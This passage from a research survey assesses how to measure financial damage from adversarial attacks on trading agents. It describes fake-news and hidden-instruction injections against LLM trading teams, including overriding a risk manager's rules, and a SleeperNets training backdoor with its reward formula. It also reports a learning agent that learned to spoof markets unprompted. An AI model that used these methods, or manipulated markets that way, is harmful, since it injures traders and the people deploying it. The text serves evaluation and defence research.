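The simulator records who placed each order, so it can identify these trades. The ratio was between 10% and 18%. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attacker did most of its damage indirectly, by creating order books unlike those the victim had trained on.

The printed formula does not quite measure a share of losses, because the cumulative reduction implies that the victims usually still made a small profit under attack. When total returns are positive, a positive ratio would mean that the victim gained from its trades with the attacker. The paper's interpretation is correct only if the program counted losses instead of returns.

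If it did, between 82% and 90% of the losses came from trades with others. Some of those losses could come from changed decisions, as the authors believe, and others from worse prices on trades the victim would have made anyway. The victim would also have lost money on some trades without an attack. The loss hit ratio rules out a simple transfer from victim to attacker as the main cause, but it cannot separate these other causes.

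### A limit on capital

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) limit how much money the attacker can use. They attack price-prediction models rather than trading agents. The models read one minute of order-book data and predict whether a stock's size-weighted average quoted price will rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. The attacker adds orders to recorded Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia.

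The paper measures the size of an attack in three ways:

- **Cost** is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, without fees.
- **Capital required** is the money the attacker would need if other traders filled all of its orders.
- **Relative size** is the attacker's orders as a percentage of all the shares in the visible order book.

The attack cost the attacker less than one dollar on average. Few orders trade within a minute, and prices rise about as often as they fall, so the attacker's gains and losses nearly cancel. Because a limit on cost would not have constrained the attacker, Goldblum and colleagues capped the attacker's capital at 100,000 dollars instead.

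Within that cap, successful attacks on one of the neural networks that predicted Ford's price needed about $24,000 on average and cut its accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million cut it by only 3.4 percentage points, so the choice of orders mattered much more than the amount of money. Ataiefard and Hemmati report no comparison with random orders, so any trader who spent as much in the same market might have caused some of the damage they found.

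The same kind of network for Nvidia lost only 8.1 points. At the time, Nvidia's shares cost about twenty times as much as Ford's and traded about a fifth as often, so an attacker with limited capital could change the order book only in coarse steps.

These attacks assumed that the attacker knew both the network and the next minute of market data. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested fixed patterns of orders, prepared in advance on one model and used against another. They counted only cases in which the model's original prediction was correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted. The patterns fooled the other models in 12% to 40% of these cases, with orders that made up about 1% of the shares in the order book.

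Goldblum and colleagues' average cost of less than one dollar is not directly comparable with Ataiefard and Hemmati's losses of 14% to 43%, because the experiments measure different situations. Recorded data does not change in response to an attacker's orders, and one minute leaves little time for those orders to trade. Goldblum and colleagues also measure only wrong predictions, so their results give the attacker's cost but not the victim's loss.

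### Bystanders who gain

Byrd (2022) reports figures for everyone in a simulated market. The market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict the next price move. Half of the 1,000 traded when the price differed from their own estimate of the share's value, and the other half placed partly random orders. Byrd added a reinforcement learning agent whose reward was its trading profit less a small transaction cost.

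Nobody told the agent to manipulate the market, but when it was able to cancel orders, it learned to spoof. Byrd's detector, which gives a score from 0 for honest trading to 1 for spoofing, gave its behaviour an average of 0.755. These are the average daily results for the setting in which the agent earned most:

| Traders | Number | Profit per trader | Profit of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 1 | $120,997 | $0.12 million |
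| Order-book readers | 9 | −$546,697 | −$4.92 million |
| Fastest order-book reader | 1 | −$101,012 | −$0.10 million |
| Traders with a value estimate | 500 | $2,068 | $1.03 million |
| Partly random traders | 500 | $7,732 | $3.87 million |

Byrd reports only the profit per trader, which doesn't show how much money moved between groups. When each group's figure is multiplied by its number of traders, the gains and losses sum to almost zero. The spoofer gained 2.4% of what the order-book readers lost, and nearly all the rest went to traders who had done nothing wrong. Across the settings Byrd tested for this agent, the spoofer's share was between about 1% and 4%. An investigator who used the spoofer's profit to estimate the harm would therefore have missed at least 96% of it.

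The other traders probably gained by taking the other side of the misled order-book readers' bad trades. Byrd suggests instead that they gained because the order-book readers could no longer exploit them. But the order-book readers had little exploitation to give up, since the ten of them together lost about 14,000 dollars a day even when the learning agent could not cancel orders and so could not spoof.

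The spoofer's profit also did not rise with the victims' losses. With the largest false orders that Byrd tested, the order-book readers lost 40% more than in the table, while the spoofer earned about half as much. Ranking attacks by the attacker's profit would place this version below the one in the table, even though it did more harm.

The spoofer occasionally suffered very large losses, probably when other traders filled orders that it meant to cancel. An average profit does not show this risk. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) includes the risk in the attacker's expected cost. In its model, a manipulator does not spoof if the expected loss from an unwanted trade is too large compared with the expected gain from the trade it wants.

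### Profits with little or no measured victim loss

In later work, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) gave a learning trader a language model to write social media posts. Another trader bought and sold based on the mood of the posts it read. When the learning trader could post, its profit rose by 50% and the other trader's losses grew by 14%.

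Averaged over nine stocks, the learning trader's daily profit rose from about 533 to 803 dollars, while the victim's daily loss grew from 17.30 to 19.75 dollars. The victim's extra loss of 2.45 dollars could account for less than 1% of the learning trader's extra profit. Simply sharing the market with the learning trader had hurt the victim more, turning its average daily profit of about 11 dollars into the loss of 17.30.

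Both changes are also small compared with the variation between trials. If the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the standard error would be about 200 dollars for the attacker's 270-dollar gain and about 14 dollars for the victim's extra loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the posts raised the attacker's profit, and it does not show that they increased the victim's loss.

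A trader can also learn to profit from someone else's orders without sending false signals. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) put a learning market maker in a simulated market with a trader who was gradually carrying out one large order. They measured the trader's slippage, the gap between the price when the order started and the price the trader got. Before the market maker had trained against such orders, large ones could cause it heavy losses. Its annual Sharpe ratio was about 129 when it traded without the other agent, and −96 or −92 against the heaviest orders. They then trained the market maker while telling it whether a large order was under way and in which direction. They did not find that higher profits for the market maker necessarily meant significantly higher slippage for the other trader.

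Some studies of manipulation have no victim. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a "manipulator" on recorded cryptocurrency prices, with a bonus for frequent trading. The agent trained alone and could not move the price, so its results describe its own risk and return, not the effect of manipulation on a market or another trader.

In Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo's *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), the agent's trades move the price according to a formula, and the model has no other traders. The agent starts and ends each run without shares, so any expected profit comes from its own effect on the price. It learned to make a small average profit when volatility was low or intermediate. An alternative method, which first estimated the formula's parameters from the same number of simulated runs,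 lost money on average. At the highest volatility tested, which was based on real Microsoft share prices, the learning agent's profit varied so much from run to run that Tsaknaki and colleagues could not distinguish its average from zero.

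## Whether a changed decision costs money

An attacker can steer an agent into a trade it would not otherwise have made and still leave it richer, as happened briefly to Faghan and colleagues' TensorTrade agent. Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars in cash would wait if it saw the true data, but a false observation makes it buy 50 shares at 100 dollars. When it sells them the next day, it earns 150 dollars if the price has risen to 103 and loses 150 dollars if the price has fallen to 97, but the action-change rate is the same in both cases.

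For one asset on recorded prices, the general rule is

change in final net worth = Σ (h′_t − h_t) · (p_{t+1} − p_t) − extra trading costs

h′ and h are the shares held in the attacked and clean runs, and p is the price. The attack creates the gap between the two holdings, but the attacker can't control whether that gap loses money without predicting the price change that follows or moving the market. Steering and loss are therefore separate quantities, and only steering can be measured from the decisions alone.

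Forced trades still tend to lose money, for two reasons. The agent pays trading costs whichever way the price moves, which is how Chen and colleagues' attacks emptied an account. The agent also loses any benefit from its own skill, but that loss is hard to detect. Suppose that forced trades earn 0.1% less on average than the agent's own choices would have, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 2%. On a 5,000-dollar position, the average loss is 5 dollars and the standard deviation is 100 dollars. A researcher would need about (2 × 2 / 0.1)² = 1,600 independent forced trades for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. A single run can therefore show that an attack changed the agent's decisions without showing how much such attacks usually cost.

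### A false record of holdings

Several recent experiments report both whether an attack changed the agent's decisions and how the agent's money was affected. Most of them use general-purpose language models, which read prices, news and account records as text, follow written instructions and answer with a trade. Unlike the reinforcement learners in the earlier sections, these models were not trained on a trading reward, so there is no total reward to compare with net worth. The rule above still applies because it depends only on what the agent holds.

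*TradeTrap* gave each agent $5,000 to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks in October 2025, without trading costs. In the tampering test mentioned earlier, the attacker changed only what the agents read about their holdings, while a separate log kept the true figures. One agent gained about two percentage points and another lost 61%. The first agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, always read that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest position grew from 26% of the account to 44% on average. Prices were rising, so the extra shares raised its return.

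The second agent follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. It always read that it still held stock, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and profits only if the price falls. The agent lost money because it kept increasing its short position in a rising market.

In a falling market, the first agent would have lost money on its extra shares and the second would have profited from its short position. The size of the false position also mattered. The first agent had 88% of its capital in the market on average, while the second had positions worth more than six times its capital.

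*TradeTrap* reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, which investors would normally consider good, for the agent that lost 61%. The ratio uses the average of each period's returns, which can be positive even when the account shrinks. For example, an account that loses 60% and then gains 100% has an average return of 20%, but ends with 80% of its starting money.

In a test with fake news, the measured damage depended heavily on which clean run was used for comparison. The first agent earned 7.81% without a news feed, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when fake news was added. Its return with fake news was therefore 2.55 points lower than without a feed and 6.33 points lower than with real news. The second comparison is fairer because both runs had a news feed. For the second agent, the paper describes a return of 5.83% under fake news as close to the clean baseline, but its other tables put the clean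 return at 0.91% or 0.99%. Either the fake news raised this agent's return by almost five points, or the paper leaves out a clean run with real news.

### Injected news

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured steering on a larger scale. Their agent could buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks, and their attacker could only publish false posts that the agent read as news. The posts changed the agent's action or the size of its order in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for attempts to override its instructions. In a separate set of trials, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted.

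The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Wang and Saxena also tried five of the strongest attacks on GPT-5 and changed 45% of its decisions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Current models may be harder to steer, but how much money a changed decision would cost is still uncertain.

Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks to measure how much money a changed decision costs. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. After a false post that pushed it to buy, it took positions worth about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power. But a single false post did not reduce the agent's final account value on average. Compared with the run without a false post, the account ended $30 higher when the post pushed the agent to buy and $125 higher when it pushed the agent to sell.

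The effects were larger when the false posts continued throughout the two months. The table shows the attacked result minus the clean one, with drawdown in percentage points.

| Stock | Pushed to buy: dollars | Pushed to buy: drawdown | Pushed to sell: dollars | Pushed to sell: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −698 | +15.4 | +45 | −1.5 |
| Microsoft | +503 | +16.7 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Alphabet | +668 | +6.5 | −783 | −4.5 |
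| Meta | +823 | +3.4 | +353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +4,904 | +4.6 | −799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +1,654 | +0.7 | −670 | −4.7 |
| Average | +1,309 | +7.9 | −309 | −4.1 |

The push to buy raised the agent's final net worth in five of the six stocks but deepened its maximum drawdown in all six. With Microsoft, the agent ended 503 dollars ahead of the clean run, but its maximum drawdown was 16.7 points deeper. The push to sell kept the agent out of the market more, which reduced its drawdowns and, on average, its profit. The push to buy was therefore more harmful by drawdown, but the push to sell was more harmful by final net worth.

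With Meta, the agent did better under either push than in its clean run, so its own trades must have been worse than the trades it made under attack. The damage from an attack therefore depends on how good the agent was to begin with.

Wang and Saxena write in a caption that "the attacker sets the sign of the victim's outcome", but the Apple and Meta results contradict this. Their main text says more accurately that the attack controls the decision, while the market determines whether the agent gains or loses. If the six stocks count as independent tests, the average gain of 1,309 dollars has a standard error of about 780 dollars and the average loss of 309 dollars has one of about 200 dollars, so neither is clearly different from zero. The three repetitions per stock do little to reduce this uncertainty because they all used the same prices.

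### False signals in teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents, such as analysts, a trader and a risk manager. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* tested such a team on four stocks and bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026. To measure the financial effect of one changed decision, the researchers took the sequence of daily decisions made without an attack, replaced a single day's decision with the one made under attack, and recalculated the final value of a 100,000-dollar account. Each figure below is the average result of two versions of the attack, one aimed at buying and one aimed at selling.

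| Attack | Decisions steered | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the risk manager's rules | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Replace a researcher with a biased one | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Hide instructions in social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| Plant false news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Reverse the trader's objective | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager steered twice as many decisions as any other attack but was not the most expensive. Dividing the average change by the success rate gives a loss of roughly 44 dollars per steered decision for this attack and 126 dollars for the biased researcher.

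The median is usually zero because a "buy" in the simulated account invests all the money and a "sell" closes the whole position, so a false "buy" has no effect if the agent is already invested. The last attack turns a "buy" into a "sell" or the reverse, which is more likely to change the position. More than half of its successes lost money, but a few large gains outweighed those losses. If false purchases gained money and false sales lost it, the two would partly cancel in the averages.

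The researchers also attacked simplified teams of three analysts throughout the quarter, always pushing them to buy. The next table shows the steering rates and the change in return, in percentage points, for teams that used GPT-4.1.

| How the team decides | False news: steered | False news: return | Hidden instructions: steered | Hidden instructions: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | −12.01 | 51.2% | −12.38 |
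| Reports passed along a chain | 41.6% | −5.02 | 44.8% | −4.33 |
| One agent combines the reports | 23.6% | −4.00 | 33.2% | −1.45 |
| Analysts revise, then combine | 14.2% | −3.20 | 28.1% | −6.46 |

The teams rank in the same order by steering and by loss under false news, but voting lost more than twice as much as the chain despite a similar steering rate. Under hidden instructions, the team that was hardest to steer had the second-largest loss. Steering can therefore be a useful warning of losses, but it does not determine their size.

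The attack probably hurt the voting team's return because it made the team buy assets that were falling. Without an attack, 293 of the team's 305 decisions were to hold, so it must have kept much of its money in cash. It beat buying and keeping each asset by 12.27 points, which suggests that the assets fell overall. Under attack, it bought them and lost almost all of that advantage. In a rising quarter, the same purchases could have raised its return.

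Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured an earlier stage, the agents' forecasts. They define the belief shift as the average forecast under attack minus the average forecast in the clean run, so a negative value means the agents became more pessimistic. Their team of agents traded Apple shares in November 2021, and the attacker controlled between 15% and 75% of the social media posts that the team read.

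When all the false posts were negative, the forecast of the analyst who read them fell by 0.78 to 1.41. The agent that combined this forecast with two other analysts' views shifted by only 0.41 to 0.64. Returns fell by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. Apple's share price rose by about a tenth that month, so a more pessimistic agent earned less. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that a one-sided story could have quite different effects during a long market decline.

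Random posts, positive or negative with equal chance, raised the forecasts slightly and raised returns by 0.9 to 2.3 points. When Sua and colleagues repeated the test with another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the random posts lowered the analyst's forecast, but returns still rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The direction of the forecast change therefore did not predict whether the team gained or lost, and optimism in a rising month does not explain both gains. The differences are small and come from five runs on one stock in one month, so they may be due to chance.

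A false story can also spread through a team of agents without changing its decision. In Wang and Saxena's tests, an intermediate agent's work contained traces of the false story in every run. The final action changed in only 9% of runs when one agent combined three analysts' reports before the trader acted, but in 74% when the analysts debated each other. Finding the false story inside a system is therefore poor evidence that the trade changed, let alone that it lost money.

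### Faults planted during training

In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with training so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observation. The agent then takes an action that the attacker picked in advance. An ordinary test run would not reveal this fault. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) designed such an attack in *SleeperNets* for an intruder who can alter observations and rewards on the computer where the agent trains.

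The attacker inserts the trigger into a few recorded observations and changes the reward at those steps to

r′ = 1 − γ·V(s′) for the target action, and r′ = −γ·V(s′) for any other action

V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from the next situation onward. The agent learns from r′ + γ·V(s′), and r′ includes −γ·V(s′), so the two terms cancel. This leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action, so the target action looks best whatever its consequences. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, stops the altered steps from affecting the values of normal situations. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under this altered training is also a best policy on clean data. In practice, this result holds only approximately, because the attacker has to estimate V from completed episodes and uses adjustable constants.

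Rathbun and colleagues' six test tasks included trading bitcoin on daily prices from 2020 to 2024. The trigger was an extra entry in the observation, normally 0, which the attacker set to 1. The target action was to bet the whole account on a price fall. The attacker could alter at most 0.005% of the training observations. When the researchers added the trigger to every observation in an episode, the agent chose the target action 100% of the time. Without the trigger, it earned 100% of the reward of an agent trained without the attack, on a scale capped at 100%.

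They also tested two earlier backdoor methods on the same task. These succeeded 97.5% and 38.8% of the time, and both agents again earned 100% of the normal reward on clean data. Clean reward therefore gives no information about the hidden fault, including how often the trigger works, because preserving that reward is one of the attack's goals.

Running the same agent on the same prices with and without the trigger would measure the financial damage. Rathbun and colleagues report how often the trigger worked but not how much money the agent lost. They point out that the agent can correct its position the next day, which limits the risk from one trigger to a single day's price change. Suppose the agent would have been fully invested in bitcoin. The trigger turns a 3% gain into a 3% loss if the price rises by 3%, and a 3% loss into a 3% gain if the price falls by 3%. An attacker who knew of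 important news in advance could avoid this uncertainty by choosing which day to use the trigger.

### Attacks that aim at a behaviour

Some attackers may not care whether the victim loses money. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that low reward is too vague a goal for an attack. In their example, a robot is supposed to collect coins, but an attacker wants it to hit a bomb. Minimising the robot's reward only keeps it away from the coins, so the attacker needs to steer it to the bomb.

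Their method first uses comparisons between pairs of short behaviour clips to learn what the attacker wants. In the experiments, a scripted program made these comparisons instead of a person. The method then trains a model policy that behaves in the desired way. It also trains an attacker to alter the victim's observations until the victim's action probabilities resemble the model policy's. The attacker does not need to know the victim's reward.

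Bai and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, not on trading agents. An attack succeeded if the arm moved an object to the attacker's chosen place or did the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it had learned to open. Their attack's success rates ranged from 72.5% to 99% across 16 tasks. The strongest older method did better in only two of them, even when it received the true reward for the attacker's goal. They gave the older methods the new goal too, so the comparison shows that their training method works well, but it does not measure how much an attacker gains by aiming for something other than low reward.

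An attacker might want a trading agent to make a large purchase at a particular minute, so that the attacker can sell shares at a better price. The attack succeeds if the agent buys at that minute, even if the price keeps rising afterwards and the agent makes a profit.

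## How to compare attacks fairly

Most of the experiments described so far cannot be compared, because their agents, markets, trading costs and limits on the attacker all differed. To find out which of two attacks does more damage, a researcher has to test both on the same agent under the same conditions.

### Runs that differ only in the attack

The clean run and every attacked run should use the same trained agent, market data, starting account, trading costs and random numbers. If the agent sometimes acts at random, or a simulator generates other traders' orders, even two clean runs will end with different amounts of money. Starting every run from the same seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, removes much of this noise. The market and the agent should draw from separate sequences. Otherwise, one extra draw by the attacked agent would shift all the later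 ones and change the other traders' orders for reasons unrelated to the agent's trades.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, present an open-source library that automates much of this work. It gives agents, attacks, defences and measures a common format, runs them at the same attack strengths, and computes each episode's seed from the experiment's seed s and the episode's number n:

episode seed = (10,007 × s + n) mod 2³¹

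Episode 12, for example, starts from the same seed under every attack. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, running 600 episodes for each. The agents landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated highway, and none traded.

The table shows results for two undefended agents on the landing task, one trained with DQN and one with SAC, an actor-critic method. Each score is averaged over several attack strengths, and a score of 1 means the agent did as well as in the clean runs. The JSMA attack changes only the most influential numbers in the observation.

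| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

FGSM did the most harm to the DQN agent and the least to the SAC agent. The paper calls JSMA the weakest attack on this task, but it harmed the SAC agent more than FGSM did. On the highway, no attack lowered any undefended agent's score by more than about 3%. A ranking of attacks is therefore weak evidence about the attacks themselves unless it covers several agents and tasks.

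### Budgets in different units

An attack budget can limit the size of each change, the number of steps attacked, the volume of orders or the money spent. No fixed formula converts one of these limits into another. A bound of 0.1% on each price, for example, does not restrict how often the attacker acts. The order volume needed to move a price by a given amount depends on the orders waiting in the book at that moment. The money spent then depends on the share price and on how many of the attacker's orders other traders fill, since an unfilled order ties up capital but may cost nothing.

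The number of steps attacked is a particularly poor guide to how much damage an attack does. Li and colleagues compared three attacks on an agent that plays the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. All three changed the agent's action in at least 98% of attempts. The attack that struck least often, at 4% of steps, did the most damage, leaving the agent with an average score of −11.44. The agent averaged −8.69 under the attack that struck at 15% of steps and −9.38 under the one that struck at 56%.

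The same value of ε can allow changes of different sizes. Mohan and colleagues use the same values for all agents, but for DQN ε limits the change in each number, while for SAC it limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The landing task has eight numbers per observation. If ε is 0.05, the attacker of the DQN agent could move each number by 0.05, which gives a length of 0.05 × √8, or about 0.14. This is almost three times the length allowed under the SAC limit.

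A limit on the average change across price paths also lets the attacker concentrate on the paths where the agent is most vulnerable. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* lets the attacker divide a budget δ among many simulated paths. If the limit applies to the root mean square of the changes, moving one path in a hundred by 10δ uses as much of the budget as moving every path by δ.

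Direct comparison is best reserved for attacks with the same kind of access and the same kind of limit. A data-feed attack and an order-placing attack can still appear in one table, with each budget in its own unit, but readers can't tell from the table which attacker had the larger budget.

A fair comparison also matches the effort put into each attack. Faghan and colleagues cut the Carlini-Wagner search short, so their comparison with FGSM partly reflected a difference in computing time. For attackers that learn, the training settings matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six simulated robot controllers. The strongest 5% of combinations against one controller overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Reusing settings tuned on one agent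 can therefore make another agent look safer than it is.

Andam and colleagues show that a controller can score well on the average or median result over all attackers even if a few attackers defeat it completely. They instead report the controller's lowest result and its average result against the most harmful few per cent of attackers. When a researcher picks the most harmful of hundreds of attackers, some of its apparent strength is luck, so the researcher should run it again on new episodes before reporting the damage.

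### A control that makes random changes

A random control, like the one in Nehemya and colleagues' experiment, can measure how much of a loss comes from noisier data alone. For FGSM, the control moves each number up or down by ε with equal probability, at the same steps as the attack and with the same corrections to impossible prices. For an order-placing attack, the control places the same number of orders, of the same size, at random times and prices. The control needs many runs, because a single one might help the agent by chance. Subtracting the control's average loss from the attack's gives the loss due to the attack's design.

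Mohan and colleagues did not report a random control, but one of their defences adds random noise to each observation. JSMA alone lowered the DQN agent's score on the landing task from 1 to 0.920, and adding the noise lowered it further, to 0.813, a larger drop than the attack itself caused. The noise might have a different effect without an attack, but this result is reason enough not to attribute all of JSMA's damage to its careful choice of numbers.

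A separate control can test whether the timing of attacks matters. Li and colleagues compared their learned attacker with one that spread its attacks uniformly over the game. The learned attacker scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other two. But their score also rewards attacking rarely, so a uniform attacker that made the same number of attacks would isolate the value of timing better.

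Comparisons of ways to train agents to withstand bad conditions can also be unfair. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) compares a market maker trained in randomly chosen simulated markets with one trained against an adversary that picks unfavourable markets. On the worst tenth of outcomes, the market maker trained against the adversary did better in only 9 of 19 test markets. But the random training also varied how orders cluster and how trades affect prices, which this adversary could not change. The paper's own method, which let the adversary change these features too, beat random training in 18 markets. That method also gave the market maker a network with memory, which the randomly trained one lacked, so the adversary may not be the reason for the improvement.

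### A curve instead of a single point

The damage at one attack budget is a poor guide to the damage at another. In the deep-hedging study, a network learned to offset the risk of an option, a contract whose payout depends on a later share price. The loss in the table is the average over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes. One attack changed the simulated share prices and the other changed both the prices and their variance, so both attacks altered the market itself as well as what the network observed.

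| Budget δ | Loss, prices changed | Loss, prices and variance changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 7.74 |

In the price attack, the first 0.01 of budget adds about 0.036 to the loss. At that rate, the loss would reach about 3.7 at a budget of 0.5, less than half the measured value. Extrapolating from tiny changes would therefore badly underestimate the damage from large ones.

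Changing both prices and variance does slightly more damage than changing prices alone up to a budget of 0.3, but less at 0.5. A perfect search could not produce this result, because an attacker who may change both can always leave the variance alone. The search must have missed a more damaging attack at 0.5. Any measured loss is therefore only a lower bound on the damage an attacker with that budget could do.

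Mohan and colleagues summarize each curve as the area under it divided by the clean result. This is convenient for 192 combinations but hides the curve's shape. Suppose one agent earns 100 at every budget up to 0.025 and nothing at 0.05, while another drops from 100 to 75 at the smallest budget and stays there. With straight lines between the paper's five budgets, the agents score 0.75 and 0.76. These similar scores hide the fact that only the first agent withstands weak attacks and loses everything to a strong one, so papers should print the curves along with the areas.

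### Percentages and averages of ratios

A percentage change is meaningful only if the quantity has a natural zero. In the deep-hedging study, the loss rises by 6.15, or 319%, over the whole curve. The researchers set the payment that the hedger receives for the option to zero, because a fixed payment does not change the best hedge. If they had set it to 1.50, every loss would be 1.50 lower, and the same rise of 6.15 would be 1,436%. With a payment of 2.00, the clean result would be a small gain and the percentage would be negative, even though the attack is the same.

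This is probably why some of Mohan and colleagues' scores are so extreme. On the landing task, a defence that clips unusual values gave the DQN agent scores of about −0.5 and an agent trained with PPO, another actor-critic method, scores of about −16.6. The PPO agent performed close to the level of random play, and if its clean reward was near zero, dividing by it would make almost any change look very large.

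Li and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the distance from the best possible score by the range of possible scores. For the most harmful Pong attack, this gives (21 + 11.44) / 42, or 0.77, and adding a constant to every score would not change the result. A trading account has no best possible value, but dividing the dollar loss by the starting capital works if every attack is tested on an account of the same size.

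Averaging percentages makes matters worse, as three invented trades show:

| Trade | Clean profit | Attacked profit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $80.00 | 20% |
| 2 | $50.00 | $40.00 | 20% |
| 3 | $0.10 | −$9.90 | 10,000% |
| Total | $150.10 | $110.10 | 27% |

The average of the three percentages is 3,347%, nearly all of it from a trade that lost ten dollars. If the third trade had lost 10 cents without the attack and $10.10 with it, its fall would be −10,000% and the average would be −3,320%, as if the attack had helped. Ataiefard and Hemmati's 139.4% cut in profit is an average of this kind. Adding up the dollars before dividing avoids these extreme percentages, as long as the total without the attack is well above zero.

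### How many results there really are

Fifty episodes from the same month do not give fifty independent results, because an attack that costs the agent money in one episode of a falling month will probably do so in the others too. When the attack's effects in any two episodes have a correlation of ρ, n episodes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 50 episodes and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Extra seeds do not help if the agent always takes its top-ranked action on recorded prices, because every run will be identical. The researcher needs separate market periods, and can average the effect within each period and treat each average as one result. A simulator can supply as many independent days as anyone wants, but they all share its assumptions.

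Each attacked run is paired with a clean run, so the test should use the difference within each pair. Suppose ten clean episodes earn $0, $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $9,000, and an attack reduces each result by about $100. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test treats the clean and attacked results as separate samples and measures the largest gap between the shares of each that fall below the same value. Here the gap is one tenth, which is no evidence of a difference. But the attack lowered all ten results, and if it were equally likely to raise or lower each one, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024.

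The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the direction of each difference and its rank by size. Xia and colleagues used it to compare their trading agent with 11 alternatives on nine exchange-traded funds. Their smallest p-value, 0.00195, is 1/512, the lowest that nine pairs can give in a one-sided test. They ran 33 tests, and the simplest correction for that number requires a p-value below 0.0015, so no result from nine funds could have passed. The funds are also not independent, since they share the same years and three of them track US stock indices.

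At least one of the p-values is wrong. The paper reports p = 0.00195 for its agent having smaller drawdowns than a method called RARL, which would require its agent to have the smaller drawdown on all nine funds. But on the gold fund, its agent's maximum drawdown was 8.33% and RARL's was 2.84%. Recalculating from the printed results gives a p-value of about 0.037.

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, should draw whole pairs for the same reason. Yang and Xu instead resample each method's results separately to test whether their market maker ends with a more one-sided inventory than the other methods. They report p-values of 0.504 and 0.501 for two quite different gaps. Counting how often the resampled gap exceeds the observed one would give about one half whatever the data, so these values are poor evidence that the inventory is safe.

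### What studies of robust trading measure

Studies of robust trading measure how well an agent copes with bad conditions, and the same measures suit attacks. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* that studies of market making mostly use profit and loss, inventory risk, execution quality or Sharpe ratios. They also find that too much caution can reduce profit in markets with little trading, because fewer of the agent's orders get filled. This is a reason to report profit under normal conditions alongside losses under stress. Xia and colleagues use annual return, the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown.

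Yang and Xu report final wealth and the Sharpe ratio but rely mainly on the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The choice of measure changes the ranking in one of their test markets, where prices drift down. Their method had slightly higher average wealth than random training there (27.9 against 27.3) but a lower CVaR (14.2 against 15.2).

Subtracting the attacked CVaR from the clean CVaR compares the worst tenth of each set of runs, which may be different episodes. Averaging the largest tenth of the paired losses shows how much damage the attack itself can do. Researchers should state which of the two they report.

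### One invented attack, five measures

The figures in this example are invented. An agent starts each day with 100,000 dollars in a simulated market and receives one point of reward for every 100 dollars of profit it books by selling. An attacker places orders to mislead the agent. The control places the same number of orders, of the same sizes, at random. Each figure is the average of 36 independent days, with matched seeds.

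| Measure | Clean | Random orders | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change rate | – | 12% | 40% |
| Total reward | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Final net worth | $100,500 | $100,440 | $99,900 |
| Maximum drawdown | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Attacker's cost | – | $900 | $1,000 |

The random orders look three times as harmful as the attack when measured by total reward, but the attack costs the agent 600 dollars of net worth and the random orders cost it only 60. The attacked agent books 480 dollars of profit, but its reward leaves out an unrealised loss of 580 dollars on the shares it still holds at the end of the average day. Subtracting the damage done by random orders leaves about 540 dollars that comes from the design of the attack.

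The agent's profit falls by 120%, from 500 dollars to a loss of 100, but the fall is only 0.6% of its capital. The attacker spends 1,000 dollars to cause 600 dollars of damage.

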